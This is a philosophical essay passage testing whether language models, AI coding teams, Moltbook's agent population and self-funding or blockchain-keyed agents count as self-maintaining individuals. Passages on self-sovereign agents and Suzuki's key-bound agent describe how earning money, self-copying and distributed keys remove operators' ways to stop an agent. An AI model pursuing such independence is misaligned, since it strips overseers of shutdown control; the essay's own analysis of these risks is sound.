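Asymmetry has to hold between a system and its surroundings, so whether a language model meets this condition depends on where the system ends. Philosophers have proposed several places to draw that boundary, mostly because they want to know what, if anything, in a language model has a mind.

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty for the individuality condition |
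|---|---|---|
| The weights | The parameters that training fixed | Using the model doesn't change them |
| A physical instance | The hardware running the model | One chip can serve many conversations, and one conversation can move between data centres |
| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | It renews neither its weights nor its hardware |
| A thread | One conversation, even if a different model takes over | The provider's software keeps it together |
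| The model with its memory and tools | sami, for example | Its files need no upkeep |
| A persona | The character that the model presents | Training largely supplied it |

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists two more framings, the collective and the lineage, which go beyond a single running system. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the thread. Beckmann and Butlin object that when a new model takes over a conversation, it can't use the old model's cache. It has to read the transcript and form its own plans, so it might end a rhyme with "habit" where the old model had planned "rabbit". They consider the virtual instance and two versions of the persona the best candidates for a mind.

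The persona is also of enactive interest because it partly sustains itself. Lu and colleagues had steered the model Qwen 3 32B into a character that claimed to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin altered the traces of this character in the cache of such a conversation, without changing the text. When the model was asked ten times who it was, its answer was always "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and always "language model" with the altered one. Each reply in character thus makes the next one more likely, much as repetition preserves the habits of Egbert's simulated robot. But the robot's habits fade without practice, whereas the traces in the cache don't change. Like the encounter in the corridor, a persona renews at most one constraint. It may be hard to dislodge, but nobody has shown that it detects when it is slipping and corrects itself.

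The model with its memory and tools is the better candidate, because what it does in one session can change what it is in later ones. Its boundary would be odd, though. For example, Claude's weights support sami but would be the same if sami had never existed, so under Montévil and Mossio's rule they are part of the environment. If sami were an individual, it would consist only of the memories, files and routines that its own activity renews.

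### Is functional organization enough?

Functionalists would question the whole test, since they hold that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a target state, and argues that there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with both. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) considers whether it is useful to describe a system by its beliefs and goals, and whether the system adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in many environments. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), systems like these can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories, though some functionalists may require an internal makeup more like ours.

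Barandiaran and Almendros reply that such views are too liberal, because not every output is an action. A functionalist can agree and define an action as an output that an intention brings about. Claude's "rabbit" fits this definition well, since the representation came before the word and helped to produce it. A better enactive reply is that nothing happens to Claude if the line doesn't rhyme. A functionalist may ask why failure should have to affect an agent, since a person whom nothing could harm might still choose to write poems. On the enactive account, people are meshes of habits, so writing would help to keep up this person's way of life. But that doesn't answer the objection if the person would be just the same without writing. Claude may therefore have intentions in the functional sense without being a minimal agent. Minimal agency doesn't require intentions either, since a bacterium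 has none and is still a minimal agent.

*A Matter of Time* holds that organizational closure doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so the dispute isn't about living matter. The paper also allows for weaker precursors of agency before closure is complete. The loop between sami's memories and its self-description might be one such precursor.

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* raises a harder challenge from within the enactive school. It argues that enactivists long thought this level of linguistic skill impossible without sense-making, so either language models make sense of things in their own non-biological way or the skill doesn't require sense-making. The paper defends the first option, partly because the second threatens the idea that human thinking depends on lived experience. Birhane and McGann (2024) had resisted the premise, arguing that language isn't a complete thing that data can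 capture. Barandiaran and Almendros in effect take the second option, since they trace the skill to text written by people who had something at stake. The second option seems better, because skill alone doesn't show that anything matters to the system, but it means giving up the old prediction that machines without a life of their own would never converse well.

Barandiaran and Almendros don't rule out future digital agents. They write that a system with norms of its own could still accept commands but could also revolt, so the lack of such norms in today's models may be a safety feature.

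## Does any multi-agent AI system maintain itself?

A group of language models could be an agent in the enactive sense if the group's activities kept one another going. No single model is such an agent, but neither is any single reaction in a cell. One way to test whether a typical design meets this condition is to list its processes, record what each depends on, and remove them one at a time.

### A coding team, process by process

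Suppose a small company sells an app, and a team of AI models looks after the app's code. One model, the lead, divides the work into tasks and assigns them to the other models, the workers. The company rents the models from an AI provider and computers from a cloud provider. This example leaves out the app's customers for now.

In the table, inference means running a model to produce text, and memory means the notes, task lists and code that one session leaves for the next. Repair means fixing the team's own scripts and restarting failed tasks, not fixing the app.

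| Process | Depends on | Enables | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Scheduling, memory, hosting, payment | Scheduling, tool calls, repair | All the team's work stops |
| Scheduling | Inference, memory, hosting | Inference | Workers finish their current tasks and get no new ones |
| Memory | Tool calls, hosting | Inference, scheduling | New sessions repeat or undo earlier work |
| Tool calls | Inference, hosting | Memory, repair | Models can describe changes but can't make them |
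| Repair | Inference, tool calls | Scheduling, tool calls | Nothing at first, but scripts fail one by one as outside services change |
| Hosting | Payment, the cloud provider's staff | All of the above | All of the above stop at once |
| Payment | The company's money | Inference, hosting | The providers cut the team off when a bill goes unpaid |

The rows for hosting and payment reflect how people usually run such systems. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's running costs into model calls, outside tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts, and observe that a human sponsor normally supplies the accounts, computing and payment. Dignum and Dignum (2025) point out in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that an agent built on a rented model pays for every call, which can come to a few hundred dollars a month. Such an agent is also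 tied to the provider's interface.

The five processes from inference to repair form one connected network. One can get from any of the five to any other by following the "enables" column, and each would stop without the rest. They therefore seem to meet clause 1.1 of the 2009 definition, even in its repaired form. Hosting and payment are outside the network because nothing the team does sustains them if the customers are left out.

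The water cycle comes close to meeting the same clause, so this result doesn't show much. Closure of constraints is stricter, because it concerns the structures that channel the work and outlast it. In a coding team, these are mainly the weights, the hardware, the harness and the files. The AI provider trained the weights, and using them doesn't change them. The hardware wears out, but the cloud provider's technicians replace it. The team constantly rewrites its files, but if it stopped, they would stay on the disk unchanged. So the team renews only structures that would last without it, and people outside the team maintain the ones that decay.

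Scripts are a partial exception. A script that connects the team to its AI provider will fail if the provider changes the interface and nobody updates the script. Suppose the workers use a repair routine to keep this script up to date, and use the connection to call the models that improve the routine. The script and the routine would then maintain each other. If both would otherwise become obsolete, they might form a closed set of two constraints.

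This is probably the best case for closure in a coding team, but it is small and fragile. The workers would have to update the script before it failed, because once it failed they couldn't reach the models they needed to fix it. Qu and colleagues also describe reliable self-modification as an open problem, since an agent that changes its own memory, prompts or strategies can break something that used to work.

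### Is the company the self-maintaining unit?

If the system includes the customers and the company's staff, it seems to maintain itself. The AI team improves the app, customers pay for it, a bookkeeper uses that money to pay the providers, and engineers look after the harness and the accounts. The providers' payment therefore depends on the team's work. On this argument, the company is what maintains itself, and the AI team is one of its organs.

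The argument is sound for a company like this one, as long as it doesn't count too much as part of the company. People would want apps whether or not the company existed, so by Lewis-Martin's rule its customers are part of its environment. So is the cloud provider, which would carry on without this client. The self-maintaining system is the company's own set of positions and routines, such as billing, hiring and engineering, which runs on customers' money much as an organism runs on food.

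The AI team belongs to this set only if its work helps to sustain the company. Carlini's compiler team, for example, was an experiment. If such a project provides nothing its sponsor needs, the team depends on the sponsor without helping to sustain it, and so is not part of the set.

Even when the team earns enough to cover its running costs, closure at the level of the company is little evidence of closure at the level of the team. The company may have maintained itself just as well when people wrote the code, and it could go back to employing them. By the same reasoning, a self-service checkout is part of a shop without being an individual.

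The argument is also too strong if it limits closure to systems that include people, because the definition doesn't require them. If programs sold the app, paid the bills and arranged the hosting, the loop might close without any staff. Whether it would then be the right kind of loop depends on what the programs renewed.

### Is the lead model a central controller?

Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition rules out central controllers, but their reason applies only to a controller that follows a fixed norm and is cut off from the rest of the system. A lead model resembles a central controller, but it isn't cut off in this way if it reads the workers' reports and reassigns a task when a worker gets stuck.

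But the workers usually can't change the standard the lead uses to judge their reports. Suppose the app passes all its tests, but the script that connects the team to its AI provider is about to become obsolete. If the company has told the lead only to keep the app working, the lead may conclude that there is nothing to do, because it is responding to the state of the app and not the team. The breach therefore comes from the fixed standard, not from the lead's role as coordinator. A honeybee queen, by contrast, depends on the workers she influences.

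Removing the lead wouldn't solve the problem, since even agents that work in parallel, like Carlini's, rely on a harness that somebody else wrote.

More elaborate coordination wouldn't necessarily solve it either. Dignum and Dignum call the coordination among current AI agents shallow, and want designers to add the explicit norms, roles and institutions developed in older research on multi-agent systems. This could make a team easier to hold to account, as they intend. But if engineers wrote and updated the roles, the team would have a clearer structure without maintaining it itself. Roles would count towards closure if the agents themselves filled and renewed them, and if the roles would otherwise lapse.

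### Three kinds of boundary

Software has many boundaries, so it is easy to credit a group of programs with more individuality than it has. Three kinds are worth separating:

- **A technical boundary** controls access. An administrator decides which programs may open a folder or send a message, and the operating system enforces the decision whether or not those programs are running.
- **A boundary that the system repairs** may have come from somebody else, but the system notices when it fails and restores it. For example, a program might cancel a leaked password and issue a new one.
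- **A boundary that the system produces** exists because of the system's own processes and would disappear if they stopped, as a cell's membrane would.

A boundary fully meets the individuality condition only if the system itself produces it. Repairing a boundary is some evidence of self-maintenance, but a system can also repair a boundary that isn't its own.

The coding team has a technical boundary, which the company's engineers set up by giving its members accounts. With the right permissions, the workers might repair it. The team comes closest to producing its own boundary if the lead decides how many workers to start and when to end their sessions, since the team's activity then determines who belongs to it. But the engineers still decide which programs the lead can start, and their settings would remain if the team never ran again. An insect colony does more, since it raises its own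 members and guards its own entrances.

### A population of agents on Moltbook

An open population of agents might seem a better candidate for self-maintenance than a coding team, because it has no lead and no single employer. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, is modelled on Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls it the largest public and persistent society of agents to date, with more than two million registered, though many of them seem to do very little. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found about 185,000 active agents.

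The same study found many of the statistical regularities that researchers see in human online communities. These regularities aren't evidence of individuality, because a human forum can show them and still be a loose collection of people.

Moltbook as a whole does poorly on the removal test. If the site closed, most of its agents would carry on as before. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) explains that they have other jobs, such as personal assistant or coding agent, and use Moltbook at their discretion, much as programmers visit a question-and-answer site alongside their work. If the agents left instead, the site's servers would keep running but have nothing new to display.

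The posts do depend on one another, since a post can prompt comments that prompt more posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether this activity is "meaningfully social" or only an imitation. The answer wouldn't settle whether there is closure, because two people in a real conversation are being social even though the conversation doesn't maintain either of them.

Moltbook's technical boundary has been weak. An agent registers with an API key, which is a password for programs. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that an exposed database revealed millions of API keys, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* mentions continuing debates about how many participants are human. *Form Without Function* also cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Meta had acquired Moltbook. A company can buy the platform without buying the agents,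 because different people maintain them.

There is better evidence that the agents maintain boundaries *within* Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms across community boundaries. If a community would lose its character without this enforcement, its members are repairing something that sets it apart, somewhat as guard bees do.

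The candidate for individuality would then be a community's network of habits, which the 2009 definition allows, rather than the two million agents. But language models have learned from human writing, including forum posts where people tell each other off, so they might enforce norms anywhere, largely regardless of the community's own activity.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could hide the corrections in some communities and see whether those communities lost their distinctive norms faster than others. They would also need to find out whether the norms support one another. If members could drop any one norm without affecting the rest, the community would have a set of separate customs, not a closed network.

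### Agents that pay for their own computing

Neither the coding team nor Moltbook's population pays its own running costs, but some developers are trying to build agents that do. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it can obtain the resources it needs and keep operating without continuing human involvement.

The financial condition is simple. Over some period, the agent's expected revenue, E[R], must at least cover its costs:

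E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are inference, outside tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and retries after failures. Qu and colleagues mention one system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, and a different agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. If a single agent matched both figures, running it for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 for anything the hourly figure didn't cover. A small change in a blogging platform's rules could eliminate that margin.

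In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that fully sustained itself, and none of Masumori and colleagues' six agents did so. The later stages Qu and colleagues describe would require agents to copy themselves to new computers and revise their own code.

Sigil's Automaton, an open-source agent template that appeared in February 2026, must earn money to keep running. According to *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026), the agent wakes at intervals and checks its wallet as well as its tasks. It conserves money when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can buy servers and model calls from a marketplace called Conway Cloud, which accepts a digital currency and doesn't require a human to open an account.

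This is a real advance on the coding team, because the loop no longer has to pass through a company. The agent's earnings pay for inference, which enables it to earn more. The loop is also precarious in one respect, because every waking costs money and the loop will run down if the agent stops earning. The agent cuts back when funds are low, which looks like adaptivity, although the designer wrote that response into the template.

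But the agent pays to use a machine that it doesn't maintain. Sigil reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud, so a person was still providing the hardware, and in February nobody had verified that the marketplace could deliver at any meaningful scale. A system can rely on outside help and still maintain itself. A hermit crab lives in a shell that a snail made, but it continually rebuilds its own body. The Automaton's code and files don't need rebuilding.

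An Automaton that can't pay stops existing only if its host deletes unpaid accounts and there is no backup. Otherwise someone can revive it, as with Masumori and colleagues' agents. Qu and colleagues point out that even an agent with plenty of money stops if it is tied to one host or account and somebody shuts down that host or account.

A self-funding agent might overcome this by hiring people. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can already pay humans to do physical tasks. If an agent paid technicians to maintain its servers, the hardware would depend on the agent's activity too. The agent would also be very like a company, with positions for people to fill and software managing them. The argument that only a company closes the loop would then be partly right, since closure would still involve human workers but not human owners or managers.

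A self-funding agent's wallet gives it a clear technical boundary, because whoever has the wallet's cryptographic key controls the money. An agent that noticed its key had leaked and moved its money to a new wallet would be repairing that boundary but not producing it, since the rules of the currency separate one wallet from another whether or not the agent is running.

Closing the financial loop also wouldn't show where the agent's goals came from. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the main objective, such as survival or revenue, and that the agent changes only its methods.

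Christopher also reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to building such agents because he thinks they lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. This objection applies whether or not they are agents in the enactive sense.

### An agent tied to its key

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, August 2026) starts with individuality instead of money. It is about a single agent, not a collective, but it explicitly targets the individuality condition of the 2009 definition.

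The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights. At each step it combines five inputs with sixteen numbers that describe its previous state, then produces a new state and five outputs. An ordinary computer does these calculations and reports them to Solana, a blockchain, which is a public record that many computers keep jointly. The mechanism for identity has four parts:

1. The owner chooses a secret key, and a standard function turns it into the 416 weights. The same key always gives the same weights.
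2. To register the agent, the owner's computer publishes a public key and a short "fingerprint" of the weights. It also publishes a mathematical proof that both came from the same secret, without revealing the secret or the weights.
3. At each step, the computer proves that it used weights with the right fingerprint, started from the previously recorded state and calculated the new state correctly. It also signs the new state with the secret key.
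4. A program on the blockchain checks the proof, the signature, the fingerprint and the previous state. If any of them is wrong, it rejects the step.

One agent completed 166 steps in 2.36 days. Its computer had to restart the controlling software twice, but the blockchain rejected none of the steps. When Suzuki tried to substitute different weights, the blockchain rejected the step. Two agents with different keys diverged even though they received the same inputs, while two copies with the same key stayed identical.

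An extended version adds an economic condition for survival. The blockchain program takes 10,000 units from the agent's account at every step, and the agent can take another step only if the account holds more than 10 million. Suzuki's agent began with 12 million and had 10.32 million left after 168 steps. Without more money, it would have had to stop after 200. To check the rule, Suzuki drained another agent's account, and the blockchain rejected that agent's next step. Both agents ran on a test network where the currency has no value. The operator supplied the money, and the agent had no way to earn more.

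Suzuki claims that the agent meets only the individuality condition, and only in a limited sense. People can identify it, and it persists under its key, but it doesn't produce itself or have a metabolic boundary. In Suzuki's view, the extended versions approach the other two conditions without meeting them:

- **Interactional asymmetry:** The agent's last output helps to determine its request for the next input. But a cooperating program answers the request, and full asymmetry would require an environment that doesn't cooperate.
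- **Normativity:** The agent can't continue without funds. But Suzuki accepts that an "externally wired halt-condition" doesn't give it a norm of its own. For that, it would have to produce the organization whose survival sets the norm.

The key does give the agent a protection that the coding team lacks. An administrator can change the team's accounts at any time, but if anyone swaps the agent's weights, even its operator, the blockchain rejects the next step. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the programs that enforce these rules. To that extent, the agent's identity no longer depends on anyone choosing to keep the rules in place.

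It still isn't the kind of individuality that Barandiaran and colleagues mean, because they require a system to distinguish itself through its own activity. The key creates a very strong technical boundary, but the agent doesn't produce that boundary. Solana's computers enforce it, and the weights would match the key even if the agent never took another step. The key also doesn't determine how many agents there are. As Suzuki points out, someone could use the same key to register an agent under another program, and each would then have its own history. If the key leaked, anyone who had it could act as the agent, and the agent would have no way to replace the key or repair the boundary.

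The operator can also stop the agent by switching off the computer that makes the proofs. Suzuki regards such dependencies as important for safety. Letting the agent earn money, spreading control of the key among several parties and using independent sources of input would each remove one of the operator's ways to stop the agent. Before anyone combines these changes, Suzuki wants a mechanism that lets a group vote to pause an agent.

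### The 2015 verdict

In 2015, Stapleton and Froese concluded that neither the programs in multi-agent software nor the groups they formed were agents. They didn't distinguish themselves from their surroundings, and their goals didn't come from what they needed to persist. Stapleton and Froese thought that designers could in principle make such a group an agent, but that nobody had done so yet. The programs' joint behaviour would have to create the conditions for a new agent to emerge, which is harder than creating an interesting pattern. Even then, they said, the result would be only a multi-system agent, because its parts wouldn't be agents.

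None of the newer systems changes that verdict, but some have parts of what was missing. A coding team may be able to maintain some of its own scripts, agents on Moltbook enforce norms on one another, and the Automaton can run only while it has money. These are all different systems, and people or institutions outside each one still maintain most of what holds it together. Stapleton and Froese's point about the parts also still applies as long as single language models fail the conditions.

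A year-long trial could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could leave a team of agents to run a set of simulated services while passwords expired, interfaces changed and bills arrived. If the team was still running only because its initial budget had lasted, that would show very little. The trial would provide much stronger evidence of self-maintenance if the agents had replaced the scripts, accounts and hosts that failed, and if preventing any one of these repairs caused the others to fail too.

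## Can statistics show that a group is one individual?

Testing a group by removing its processes one at a time requires a list of those processes. The engineers who built a coding team can supply one, but there may be no list for an unfamiliar ecosystem or a few thousand programs started by different people. Several researchers have therefore tried to identify individuals from measurements alone, by working out which variables predict which others.

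### Predicting a system from its own past

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) imagine visitors to another planet who have to identify individuals without knowing what life there is like. The visitors couldn't rely on membranes or reproduction (even on Earth, most worker ants never reproduce). Krakauer and colleagues suggest looking for collections of things that carry information from their past into their future.

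They measure information in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let S and E be the present states of a system and its environment, and S′ the system's next state. The information that S and E together give about S′ can be divided in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

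I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The vertical bar means "when one already knows". In the first line, the system gets credit for everything its own state predicts, and the environment only for what it adds. In the second, the environment gets credit first. Krakauer and colleagues take three measures from these equations:

- **Organismal individuality**, I(S′; S), is how much the system's present state tells us about its next one.
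- **Colonial individuality**, I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment's. They have in mind microbes that depend on constant interaction with their surroundings, more than ant colonies.
- **Environmental determination**, I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's state.

The measures are easiest to compare when the system and the environment are each a single random bit.

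| What sets the system's next bit | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own present bit, unrelated to the environment's | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Its own present bit, which always matches the environment's | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The environment's present bit, unrelated to its own | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the two unrelated bits differ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, observation alone can't show which bit is in control. The two bits always match, so the data would look the same if the environment's bit were in control. To find out, someone would have to change one bit and leave the other alone.

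A high score also doesn't show that a system maintains itself. Suppose a large number of hard disks are each filled with a million random bits. Each disk's contents today perfectly predict its contents tomorrow, so a disk has an organismal individuality of a million bits, although it does nothing to preserve them. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that living individuals differ from other physical phenomena in having mechanisms that monitor internal states and correct errors, and that a researcher has to specify those mechanisms separately.

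Choosing the boundary between system and environment is also difficult. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, more than a million for 20 variables. Picking the division with the highest score won't work, because organismal and colonial individuality never fall when a variable moves from the environment into the system. Two unrelated disks, for example, score two million bits together. Krakauer and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for size, but they don't specify it.

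Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, adjusted the organismal score for group size, which removes the advantage of lumping two disks together. They simulated an ecosystem with 1,024 possible species that can help, harm or ignore one another, and ran it 10,000 times at each of several mutation rates. At low rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. Near the rate at which stable populations disappear, single species scored highest. When they made all the species interact with equal strength, no group larger than a pair emerged. This comparison is better evidence than the scores themselves because it shows that the groups depended on how the species affected one another.

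The study also helps with Barandiaran and colleagues' objection that correlational measures of asymmetry usually assume that statistics stay constant over time. Rajpal and colleagues avoided this assumption by comparing thousands of runs at the same generation. Engineers can rerun a team of language models in the same way, though ecologists can't rerun a forest. However, the study found no evidence of asymmetry in the groups' favour. At most mutation rates, the researchers could learn more about a group's future from its environment than about the environment's future from the group.

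### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates one part of a model from the rest. Once we know the blanket's state, learning the variables outside it gives us no more information about those inside. The idea is central to the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others about how living things persist. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that every living system has a Markov blanket and that several such systems can form a larger one with its own blanket. If having a blanket were enough to make something an individual, finding one around a group would show that the group is an individual.

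But blankets are too easy to find. Suppose sixteen programs are connected only through a shared folder. Someone with a full record of the folder would learn nothing more about one program by examining the other fifteen, so the folder is a blanket around that program. The same is true of any smaller group of the sixteen, so the folder is a blanket for all 65,534 ways to divide the programs into an inside and an outside.

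Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that researchers have conflated two ideas. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are a tool for reasoning about a statistical model. They are well supported but can't settle many philosophical questions. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments, and they require strong theoretical assumptions. In a summary of the paper, co-author Baltieri (2021) says that conclusions about what exists need additional metaphysical premises.

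Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that drawing conclusions about reality from a modelling device is dangerous, but they see a continuum between the two kinds of blanket. They may be right, since some models describe real mechanisms much more closely than others. A modeller would still need evidence from outside the statistics to show where on the continuum a particular blanket lies. Biologists have that evidence for a cell, because they know how it makes its membrane.

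### Information that a system needs in order to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure how much a system's information about its environment contributes to its continued existence. Their viability function measures the system's "degree of existence" using entropy, a measure of how widely the system's possible states are spread. Lower entropy means higher viability. They then compare the system's normal viability with its viability if the correlations between the system and its environment were scrambled. The value of the information is the viability lost when those correlations are scrambled.

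In their examples, rocks swapped between fields would be no more likely to crumble within a year, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would be in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter would probably starve if we moved it to a different forest, because its memories would no longer match the trees. The value can also be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it.

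Kolchinsky and Wolpert also measure how much of a system's information matters to its survival. Suppose a bird has hidden its food in one of eight trees, chosen at random. Remembering which tree takes three bits. The bird also remembers whether a certain stone is light or dark, which takes one more bit and makes no difference to its survival. If losing any of the first three bits would harm the bird, three of its four bits are what they call semantic information.

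This method is more relevant to agency than the previous two. It uses an intervention and bases the value of information on whether that information helps the system persist, so the researcher doesn't have to assign the system a goal. The researcher still has to choose the system, its starting conditions and the period to study. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing them to maximize semantic information, which might let a computer find agents automatically.

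However, a system can need information without maintaining itself. Suppose some programs each renew their own hosting every month with a stored password, and the provider deletes any program that fails to renew. If we swapped the passwords, none of the programs could renew, and the provider would delete them all. The passwords would therefore have a high value in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense, even though the provider's staff did nearly all the maintenance.

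### Synergy without maintenance

The methods so far test whether a group persists or has a boundary. People who work on teams of language models more often ask whether the whole is more than the sum of its parts. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) aim to make this question precise by dividing the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts: what only the first gives, what only the second gives, what either gives (redundancy), and what only the two together give (synergy). They consider a system's behaviour emergent only if the system has synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome.

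In the simplest case of synergy, two agents each send a random bit. The outcome is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| Agent 1's bit | Agent 2's bit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the outcome is uncertain by one bit. Learning that agent 1 sent a 0 leaves the first two rows, in which the outcome is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The uncertainty is still one bit, so agent 1's bit carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the outcome. The same is true of agent 2's bit. Knowing both bits removes all the uncertainty, so together they carry 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Neither agent's bit gives any information by itself, so there is no unique or redundant information, and the whole bit is synergy.

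This is the most synergy a one-bit outcome allows, yet the agents maintain nothing. They could be two coins in different cities, with someone comparing the results by phone. Losing one coin would not affect the other.

Synergy may even count slightly against persistence. Riedl and Rosas point out that losing one source can destroy synergy, whereas redundant information survives such a loss. A honeybee colony can lose many of the bees that fan the nest because others do the same job. A group that maintained itself would probably need plenty of redundancy too.

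Synergy also occurs inside a single language model. Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on attention heads, the parts of a model that compute attention. Pairs of heads in a model's middle layers showed the most synergy, and disabling the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. This shows that synergy can affect what a system does, but it doesn't show that the heads keep one another in existence.

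### Ten language models guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for synergy in groups of ten language models playing a guessing game. Each model proposes a whole number, and the group wins if the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten identical whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so to hit a target such as 137, the players can't all guess the same number.

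Riedl ran 200 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the models got only the rules. In the persona condition, each model also got a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the last condition, the models got personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

One of Riedl's measures starts with how well a group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each player's guess predicts it separately. A positive result indicates synergy. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. A test that combined all the groups was highly significant, though, and a corrected version of the measure was above zero in every condition. These results are evidence of a tendency across many groups, but the measure couldn't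 establish whether a particular group was synergistic. A different measure, based on how well the guesses of pairs of players predicted the same pairs' next guesses, also indicated synergy in all three conditions.

The conditions differed more in how stable the groups were. Riedl measured how well three players' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing in the plain and persona conditions, but they did predict the error when the models had been told to think about one another. This was mostly because pairs of players were aligned, since adding a third player to the best pair added little information. The plain groups therefore had synergy without stable coordination, rather like the two coins.

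Groups won about equally often in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl attributes this to players needing a common aim as well as different roles. Three other models, Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results, but the smaller Llama 8B's guesses usually kept swinging back and forth.

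Riedl concludes that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives". This is reasonable if it means the players' behaviour became coordinated. But a program chose the members, collected their guesses and gave them their only shared information. The game also ended when the group hit the target, so the group, like the rescuers on the beach, stopped existing when it succeeded. Riedl doesn't claim that synergy implies sophisticated cognition, and cautions that the study used only one task and that information is hard to estimate from such short games.

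### When one goal predicts the whole group

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with one goal correctly predicts what it does, including what it would do if someone intervened. This definition makes Dennett's view of agency more exact and leaves out how the group holds together.

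Their criterion compares a detailed model, which includes every member, with a simple model, in which the group is a single decision-maker. Let V be the variables in the detailed model and V* those in the simple one. A rule τ translates values from the first model into the second, and a rule ω translates interventions. The simple model is a valid summary if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

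P(τ(V) after i) = P(V* after ω(i)).

Changing something in the detailed model and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as summarizing first and then making the corresponding change. The group is a collective agent if the decision-maker in the summary always responds rationally, usually by choosing whatever best serves its goal.

But anything responds rationally if every outcome satisfies its "goal" equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also require a non-trivial agent's policy to change in some circumstances. This excludes an ordinary thermostat, which would keep switching on the heating even if the heating began to cool the room. The researchers also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member ever changes its policy and the summary keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends.

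Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic tries to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the chance of a reward is 20 per cent for action 0 and 70 per cent for action 1. The critic learns these figures and the actor chooses action 1. If someone raises the chance for action 0 to 90 per cent, the critic's prediction changes and the actor switches to action 0. Together the two parts behave exactly like one agent that aims at the reward, although neither part does so on its own.

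Sharing a goal isn't always enough to make a group one agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. So the pair is not a collective agent if each member only responds to what the other is doing, but it becomes one if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt.

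Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the result. When each country chose the median vote, the model's error was 88.6 per cent lower than that of a baseline that ignored the changes. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the error was 9.3 per cent higher than the baseline's. So collective agency can be a matter of degree and depends on how a group combines its members' preferences.

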